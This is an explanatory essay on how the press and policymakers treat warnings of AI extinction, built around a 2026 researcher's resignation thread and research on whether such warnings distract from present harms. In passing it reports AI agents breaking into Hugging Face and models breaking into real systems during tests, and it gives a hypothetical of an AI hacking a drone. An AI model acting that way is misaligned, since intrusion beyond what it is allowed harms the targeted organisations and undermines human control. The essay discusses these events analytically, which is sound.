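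*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined which dangers of AI the press reported. It used English-language articles about AI that national news sites in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, found 47,731 negative effects of AI in 16,312 of the articles and sorted them into categories. The table shows the share of those 16,312 articles that mentioned each kind of risk. An article can count in several rows.

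| Kind of risk | Examples | All regions | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation | 50.6% | 50.9% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, violent content | 8.3% | 7.6% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% | 6.7% |

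In North America, articles about societal risks outnumbered those about existential risk by more than seven to one. Allaham and colleagues collected 42,853 articles about AI, most of which mentioned no harm, and existential risk appeared in fewer than 3% of them. They concluded that the press cared more about present, tangible harms than about public figures' warnings of superintelligence.

That conclusion applies mainly to free websites, because the software could not read articles behind a paywall. GPT-4o also put about 15% of a test sample into a plainly wrong category, and such errors matter most for rare categories such as existential risk. The method counts a front-page interview with Hinton the same as a passing mention of killer robots, so the 6.7% figure may understate how much the public noticed existential risk.

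Coverage differed somewhat with an outlet's politics. Across all the countries, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos followed this up in July 2025, in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, by sorting 31,252 articles about AI from six countries under a different scheme. In the United States, right-leaning outlets most often reported malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones most often reported its social, economic and environmental costs.

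These counts end in October 2024 at the latest, long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so they can't show how much coverage extinction got in 2026. But they are evidence against the idea that the warnings of 2023 had crowded other dangers out of the news. Allaham and colleagues could run the same search on the same websites for September 2026 to see whether existential risk had overtaken any of the categories above it.

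### Jacob Coxon's post

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He was 27 and had spent three years training models, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the reply at 12.33 a.m. San Francisco time, hours after the first post. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, Hubinger estimated the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's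 account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

People with large followings and very different politics then spread the thread. A Turkish report from TRT Haber, *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı*, quotes the investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the writer Alex Berenson and the left-wing broadcaster Krystal Ball. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

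The thread had more than 100 million views by 10 September. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the figure at 169 million by 13 September, about 28 times the 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024. Mrinank Sharma's resignation post in February 2026 got about 1 million views in its first 48 hours.

These figures exaggerate the number of people involved. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a user's screen, so one person can account for several views. Lichtenberg treats views as people when he writes of "over 100 million accounts". The figures also cover different lengths of time. But the gap is too large for any plausible correction to remove.

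The forecasts changed as they spread. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" became "by 2030" in the headline of Dalmacija Danas' Croatian report, *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, and "within ten years" in TRT Haber. paddo's summary moved Hubinger's estimate the other way, from the next decade to "this decade". Neither that summary nor Lichtenberg's article mentions Hubinger's condition about regulation and a slowdown. Each change is small, but extinction by 2030 is much more alarming than extinction by 2036, and an estimate that assumes governments and companies fail to act does not account for how likely they are to fail.

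### Why this post spread

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that anger about data centres had prepared Americans to listen. In the survey he cites, 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and other polls found at least 71% opposed having one nearby. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

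Anger about data centres probably explains the reaction of American politicians better than it explains the number of views. If it were the main cause of the views, Sharma's post would probably have done better than Leike's, which appeared in 2024, when hardly anyone was campaigning against data centres. Sharma's seems to have done worse, though this is only weak evidence, since Leike was better known and Sharma posted just as opinion was turning. News outlets in Turkey, Croatia and Israel also covered Coxon, and their readers do not pay American electricity bills.

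Recent incidents are a stronger explanation. Coxon's thread mentioned the Hugging Face attack, and in the same week Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Readers who might have dismissed Leike's warning as speculation in 2024 now had examples. But a letter that more than 1,100 employees had signed within weeks of the Hugging Face attack drew much less attention, so the incidents cannot be the whole explanation.

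The messages also differed more than Lichtenberg allows when he calls Leike's post nearly identical. Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities, Sharma warned of several crises besides AI, and the July letter asked the government to support tools for pacing AI development. Coxon told readers that they might be dead by 2030 and that the people responsible knew it. Senior colleagues still at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him, and one of them gave a number. By Galtung and Ruge's criteria, Coxon's message was easily the most newsworthy of the four.

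Luck could also partly explain why some warnings spread further than others. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people listened to unknown songs and could download them. Some participants were divided into eight groups and could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could be a hit in one group and a failure in another.

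Sharing can also turn a small difference in appeal into a huge difference in reach. Suppose each view of a post leads to 0.9 further views on average, a figure invented for illustration. The total is then ten times the initial audience. If the average rises by 11%, to about 0.996, a post with the same initial audience gets 28 times as many views as before. A gap that large therefore doesn't require a cause 28 times as powerful as anything that helped Leike. Angrier readers, recent incidents, blunter wording and a few famous accounts could easily have added 11% between them.

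Organised publicity is the explanation with the least evidence. Staff at the two Tallinn-linked organisations that amuseonx pointed to shared the thread within minutes, but people who work on AI risk would probably do that without instructions. The same people presumably wanted Leike's and Sharma's warnings to spread too, so their efforts do not explain why only Coxon's did. Coxon gave interviews to Wired, Axios, CBS News, the *New York Times* and Fox News, but journalists would have pursued him anyway after 100 million views. Messages in which he arranged interviews or endorsements before posting would be much better evidence of a campaign.

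### What lasted into November

The clearest immediate effect on the public was a jump in the salience of AI in David Shor's polling, although American voters still ranked many other issues above it. Politicians had a reason to comment on AI but little reason to think it would decide an election.

Such interest often fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, realises how much a solution would cost and gradually loses interest. Institutions set up during the alarm may outlast it. Shor would have to repeat his poll over several months to show how far public interest in AI has followed this pattern.

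The headline of an early Israeli report, Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*, overstates the consequences by crediting Coxon with postponing a trillion-dollar share listing. Sam Altman had said that week that it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to go public in 2026, mainly because of growing concern about safety, but the article doesn't establish whether OpenAI had already planned to wait. Anthropic, the company Coxon had left, listed its shares in November as planned.

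The companies' promises outlasted the excitement. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published his essay on slowing down four days after the thread. Anthropic's training delay followed at the end of November, when Washington had still passed no new law. Coxon may have affected the timing of the essay, but both of Amodei's stated reasons for it predated Coxon's resignation.

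### Whether interviewers asked for evidence

In *Prospect*, Ball expressed dismay that so few journalists examined where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. On 9 September Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked him how everyone would die, and why he thought the chance was nearer to one in ten than one in a thousand.

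Bode (2026) is harsher in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*. He says that Coxon provided no evidence and had barely had time to get to know Anthropic, but that the *New York Times* still presented him as a brave rebel. He argues that doomsday stories let news companies chase clicks without challenging the wealthy and powerful. Yet this story publicized Coxon's accusation that two of the world's most valuable companies were reckless. Bode also says that Coxon's main concern was that software had become sentient. In Dalmacija Danas' translation of the thread, Coxon warns of systems that could hack anything and acquire real power, and does not mention sentience.

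Some interviewers did press Coxon. On the *New York Times* podcast *The Daily*, Natalie Kitroeff asked him exactly how AI could kill everyone. He admitted this was "actually a tough question" and suggested that a future Claude might hack into a military drone and use it to kill people. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman found this unconvincing, partly because someone would first have to connect armed drones to the public internet. Coxon's broader point was that AI systems do things for reasons people do not understand, so nobody can predict how one would kill people. That may be true, but it also means that no answer he gave to Kitroeff's question could count against him.

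Coxon also told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He was worried about where the industry was heading. He said he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, because he had left two months before he would have received any shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, though it is hard to see how accusing that company of gambling with people's lives would have benefited him financially.

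The evidence a reporter should ask for depends on the claim. Coxon said that AI researchers privately fear extinction, which reporters could check by asking other researchers. Hubinger confirmed Coxon's claim under his own name, and The Irish Times found similar fears when it spoke to employees. Given what Coxon told Axios, his claim that neither company was acting responsibly needed more support than he offered. His claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade was a forecast, so no document could prove it. An interviewer could still have asked what would have to happen first, and what would make him less worried.

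Journalists can answer that some statements are news even if nobody can verify them. If the chief engineer of an aircraft company refused to fly in its planes, a newspaper would report it without first inspecting the engines. That is a good reason to report that the head of a safety team thinks his employer has no plan, but it does not justify treating his 10% estimate as a measurement. By 19 September some journalists had turned to the argument itself. *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, an episode of the American radio programme On the Media, which covers the press, set out to explain what the programme called a feverish debate.

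### Who pays for reporting on AI

Some donors who fund AI safety research also fund journalism. The best-known scheme, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, trains reporters and supports them while they work at news organisations that have included *Time* and NBC News. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, which is also the main funder of Transformer. In 2022 Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that covers AI risk among other subjects, accepted a grant from Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation. After FTX collapsed, Vox paused the project funded by the grant and told its readers about the money.

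Critics worry that a reporter whose salary comes from such donors will give extinction more attention than it deserves, perhaps without noticing. Training could have a similar effect by teaching reporters whom to call for comment. Defenders reply that editors at the host organisations still decide what to publish, and that few newsrooms could otherwise afford a specialist. Zuckerman reports that Katherine Maher, head of the American broadcaster NPR, estimates that news organisations' advertising revenue has fallen by 80% in twenty years. A publication can also criticise a field that its main funder supports, as Transformer has done in its articles on the insularity of AI safety.

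Other financial interests encourage different coverage. The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit, pays for investigations into the harm that algorithms already do. OpenAI has paid several publishers, including News Corp and Axel Springer, to use their articles, while the *New York Times* sued it for copyright infringement in 2023. A reader who distrusts reporters with a grant from Coefficient Giving also has some reason to distrust those whose employer sells articles to OpenAI or is suing it.

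By October 2024, existential risk appeared in only 7% of the articles about AI's harms that Allaham and colleagues counted, so if donors wanted to fill the news with warnings of extinction, they had little success. The BBC, CBS News and Fox News didn't need a grant to cover a resignation that the whole industry was discussing. Donors' money probably matters more when there is no such news and an editor has to decide whether a reporter can spend three weeks on a story about AI safety.

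## Whether talk of extinction takes attention from present harms

In June 2023, a few weeks after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors were stating the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms.

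*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* summarises two reasons they gave. The first is that talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to race to build them, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk.

Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case that year in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of wages. They accused AI companies of publishing bad science that would "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They cited the voluntary promises executives made to President Biden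 in the summer of 2023 as an example of the result, and called those promises toothless. In January 2026, Bender still thought the immediate risks mattered more, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026).

### The premises

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets the argument out roughly as follows.

1. Talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.
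2. If it does all this, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.
3. Talk of existential risk therefore distracts people from the harm AI does today.

The paper gives reasons to doubt that such talk has these effects. ChatGPT could explain both the fear of AI and the almost eightfold rise in generative AI investment in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Companies also discuss present failings when they have to. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Later that year Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

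The paper concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. Many of its examples are single cases. One of its seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper shows that critics have not proved their claim, but it does not show that the claim is false.

The second premise holds only if attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Price and Connelly think it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. That is a fair reply about people, but a legislative committee has a limited number of days for hearings, and hearings on one danger leave fewer days for others.

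Suppose a legislature spends 100 hours a year on AI, all of them on present harms. Warnings of extinction then raise the total to 200 hours, of which 80 go to extinction. Present harms now get 120 hours, more than before, although their share has fallen to 60%. If the total had risen only to 150 hours, with 80 still going to extinction, present harms would have got 70, fewer than before. A critic of the warnings who cites the share and a defender who cites the hours can therefore both be right. The release of ChatGPT would also have increased the total without any warnings, so a rise in hours spent on present harms does not prove that the warnings did no harm.

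"Attention" is also ambiguous. It could mean public worry about present harms, press coverage of them, funders' spending on them, or the time lawmakers devote to them. Any of these could fall while the others rose. There is little sign that present harms lost press coverage, at least up to October 2024, when existential risk appeared in only about 7% of the articles that mentioned harms from AI.

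### Three experiments on public concern

The best evidence on what the public worries about comes from three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran in 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced each sample for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

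Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in how they were written.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated AI's capability, meaning how likely it was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it occurred. The third experiment used all three measures.

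The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms, with adjusted P-values in brackets.

| Rating of present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (0.00) | Not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
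| Capability (1 to 10) | Not asked | Not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

A P-value is the chance of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance even if every hypothesis were false, so they adjusted the values upwards.

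Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact in May, when people who had read about extinction seemed to think that bias or lost jobs would matter less. After adjustment, this drop just missed the threshold for statistical significance. The same measure rose slightly in June. Weighted by sample size, the two results average to a fall of about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale.

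The June study differed from the May study in two ways, however. In May, half the participants were British, and each participant rated only one randomly chosen statement of each kind. In June, all the participants were American and rated every statement. Perhaps extinction headlines make present harms seem smaller to British readers, or to people who see only one harm instead of a list. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so anyone could check whether the May result came mainly from the British participants.

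The experiments also measured concern just after people had read five headlines. They cannot show what three years of coverage does. And the ratings did not force anyone to choose, because a person can give both extinction and fraud nine out of ten. Salience is a ranking, so it could shift even if no rating fell. (The first two experiments did include ranking questions, but the paper tests the distraction hypothesis on the ratings.)

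The main limitation of the experiments is that the participants were not editors, donors or legislators. A senator may remain just as worried about fraud but still use the month's only available hearing to discuss extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

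### Which messages make people act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from October 2025 that made people choose between messages about AI. The Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI risk, and two partner organisations asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, drawn at random from a set of 18 (three on each of six themes), and the person picked the most and least compelling.

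Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health came next, and existential risk came last. Even among people aged 18 to 24, who liked the messages about existential risk better than most groups did, it ranked only fourth out of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. In that case, a present harm rather than a warning of extinction got people interested in regulation.

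These results make it unlikely that worry about extinction had displaced Americans' concern about jobs or children by autumn 2025. They are weaker evidence on whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about jobs, because nobody measured concern before and after. Each theme also had only three messages, so a badly written one could lower the result for the whole theme, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health. The test took place almost a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation, and people might choose differently now.

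The people who ran the test are afraid of extinction. They recommend talking about jobs and children because this could create public demand for rules that would also reduce the larger danger. If campaigners take that advice, fear of extinction will lead to more publicity for present harms. Critics such as Hanna and Bender might welcome the publicity but distrust the motive, since campaigners who raise one problem to solve another may lose interest once they get the law they wanted.

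### Searches and grants after spring 2023

If warnings of extinction drew interest or money away from work on present harms, the damage should have begun to show in the months after the warnings of spring 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* relies heavily on Grunewald's analysis of those months, which was posted on a web forum for effective altruists late that year. Grunewald works in AI governance and admits to being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics.

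The analysis covered Google searches for 14 subjects, among them "algorithmic bias", copyright, and prominent critics and organisations concerned with present harms. For 11 of the 14, average interest was higher after the warnings than between ChatGPT's release and the warnings. In a simple statistical model that adjusted for general interest in AI, searches for most subjects neither rose nor fell reliably with searches for existential risk. Copyright was the main exception. When interest in existential risk was one standard deviation higher, interest in copyright was about 0.3 standard deviations lower, although searches for copyright grew strongly over the whole period.

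Searches for Bender tended to rise by 0.4 standard deviations when extinction was in the news, probably because reporters writing about a warning wanted a critic to quote. This does not quite refute her, since they may have asked her about extinction rather than present harms such as wage theft. The model also assumes that nothing apart from general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely, and Grunewald calls the evidence weak.

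Grants to some leading critics grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford also gave Hanna's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, and Humanity AI made a larger pledge in 2025.

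Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have settled the August grants before the warnings could affect them. The later pledges are better evidence of the warnings' effect. Donors who want to prevent extinction now give far more than those pledges, but this takes money from work on present harms only if some of it would otherwise have gone there. Jaan Tallinn, who has long funded research on extinction, would probably not have funded work on biased hiring software. A foundation that moved its grants from work on bias to work on extinction would be a much clearer case of distraction.

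### Summits and the EU AI Act

The critics' case is strongest in international politics. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories. Bias and discrimination appeared especially often. They describe a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and those that governments discuss. In their view, Britain's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI prioritized speculative catastrophes over documented harms.

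The review covers what researchers wrote about and does not measure how the governments divided their time. The programme for the British summit at Bletchley Park gives some evidence of that. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* defends this focus by comparing it to that of climate summits, which concentrate on global warming rather than local air pollution.

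That defence works if somebody else deals with the local problem. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, the government said the institute would not focus on bias, but gave it a team on criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child abuse. The government had narrowed the institute's work towards security, which covered some present harms but not others.

Kayser-Bril accuses Ursula von der Leyen of pushing to water down much of the EU's AI Act a few months after she repeated the extinction statement in a September 2023 speech. The dates do not fit this account well, because the EU adopted the Act in 2024 with strict duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The Commission proposed its main package of cuts, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

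He is right that the rules became weaker. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed on the omnibus in spring 2026, shortly before most of the Act was due to apply on 2 August. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the omnibus postpones the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. People who lose a job or a loan because of a biased system will therefore wait longer for protection. But from December 2026 the omnibus also bans AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material.

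The Act's duties for makers of the most powerful general models had applied since August 2025, so the EU delayed rules on present harms while rules partly about catastrophe stayed in force. A supporter of the distraction hypothesis could cite this as evidence, but cost is a simpler explanation. The duties for the most powerful models affect a handful of companies, whereas the high-risk duties affect thousands of businesses across Europe, which had complained about the expense and about missing technical standards. Kayser-Bril cites no documents in which officials argued that bias could wait because extinction was more urgent.

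### American laws

The only major US federal law squarely about AI addresses a present harm rather than extinction. Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) identifies it as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, which covers non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes.

Bills and official guidance give a fuller picture of which AI risks concern federal policymakers. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including proposals that never became law. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether the document described specific measures against them. The table shows some of the results.

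| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weak security of AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
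| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

AI that pursues its own goals, the danger behind most warnings of extinction, appears in under 6% of the 684 documents, while privacy appears almost five times as often. Critics are right that Washington neglects some present harms, notably damage to jobs and the environment, but loss of control gets about as little attention, so it can hardly have displaced them. National security, which 415 of the documents mention, is more likely to have done so. Counting dangerous capabilities and weapons would raise the share of documents about catastrophic risks, though many of those documents may concern ordinary hacking or foreign armies.

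A count of mentions gives a major bill the same weight as a minor guidance note. The collection also leaves out general laws that apply to AI without naming it, such as those against fraud or job discrimination, so it understates the protection people have against present harms.

State legislatures have been much more active on AI than Congress. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 144 new state AI laws in 2025, up from 99 in 2024. Of the 2025 laws, 67 restricted deepfakes. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* counted 64 deepfake laws passed by the middle of that year, more than a third of all those passed since 2019. Other state laws cover chatbots, algorithmic pricing and AI in employment decisions.

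Laws about catastrophic risk passed in the same year, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which apply to developers of the most advanced models (Future of Privacy Forum, *From Proposal to Passage*, 2026). Such bills were a small minority. Of the bills tracked in Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), 2.9% concerned advanced models and another 5.4% concerned AI safety, compared with 9.6% for employment and 11.7% for automated decisions and other high-risk uses.

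The pattern continued in 2026. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that more than half the states had together passed over 100 new AI laws by 1 July. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that lawmakers in 34 states introduced close to 100 bills on chatbots and that at least a dozen became law, more than in any other category. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) describes a move away from broad AI acts towards separate bills on particular harms in health care, mental health and employment.

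The number of laws makes this record look more impressive than it is. Only 28 of the 144 laws from 2025 imposed duties on private companies, and most of those covered a single industry or use. Few politicians object to a ban on fake pornography, but employers would oppose a law that limited automated hiring or firing. If talk of extinction does any harm in the states, it is probably by taking attention from difficult bills like that, which need months of a legislator's time.

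Researchers could look for such harm by comparing similar states. The critics would have good evidence if legislatures that debated bills on catastrophic risk then passed fewer strict laws on hiring or credit than legislatures that had not debated such bills. California and New York would be hard for the critics to explain, because both regulate advanced models and also pass many other laws on technology.

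### Whether the two concerns help each other

Some researchers think the distraction hypothesis is backwards. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*Time*, 2023), Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, two doctoral students working on AI safety, argued that dealing with present problems could help to prevent extinction. A government that can make a company explain why its software refused someone a loan has inspectors, legal powers and experience that it could use on a more dangerous system. Price and Connelly add that present harms can weaken a society's ability to cope with other problems, as when addictive apps worsen a mental health crisis.

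President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is the main example of concerns about extinction and present harms advancing together. It came five months after the extinction statement and covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of extinction diverts resources, called it "quite comprehensive". Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for attacking AI hype, later said he had been wrong to think that such talk distracted from present harms. He had come to think that safety and ethics campaigners had repeatedly benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

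Biden's officials had been working on bias and privacy before 2023 and might have issued a similar order, or a stronger one, without the extinction statement, so the order does not prove that warnings of extinction helped. President Trump revoked the whole order, including its provisions on both bias and powerful models, on his first day back in office in January 2025, which suggests that the two causes have common opponents.

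Preventing extinction and reducing present harms sometimes conflict as priorities. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives the example of training data. Someone worried about discrimination may want companies to spend heavily on removing bias from the data, while someone worried about a superintelligence may think this would do nothing to stop one. A company with a fixed safety budget has to choose. Publishing a model can cause a similar dispute, because outsiders can then check it for bias, but anyone can also remove its safeguards.

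Some people who fear extinction make the opposite complaint to Hanna and Bender's. They say that years of argument about bias made Republicans suspicious of the word "safety", so they refused to listen to warnings about loss of control. No experiment supports this claim either. Hoes and Gilardi's data could offer a first test, since one group read only about immediate risks and then rated existential ones.

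The division between the two camps is also less clear than it was in 2023. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, each expert could choose the three risks that worried them most for the next five years. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. All three are already causing harm and could become much worse. The attack on Hugging Face was a present harm to a company, and many researchers also saw it as the best evidence yet that AI could escape human control. A law requiring companies to report such incidents would serve both camps.
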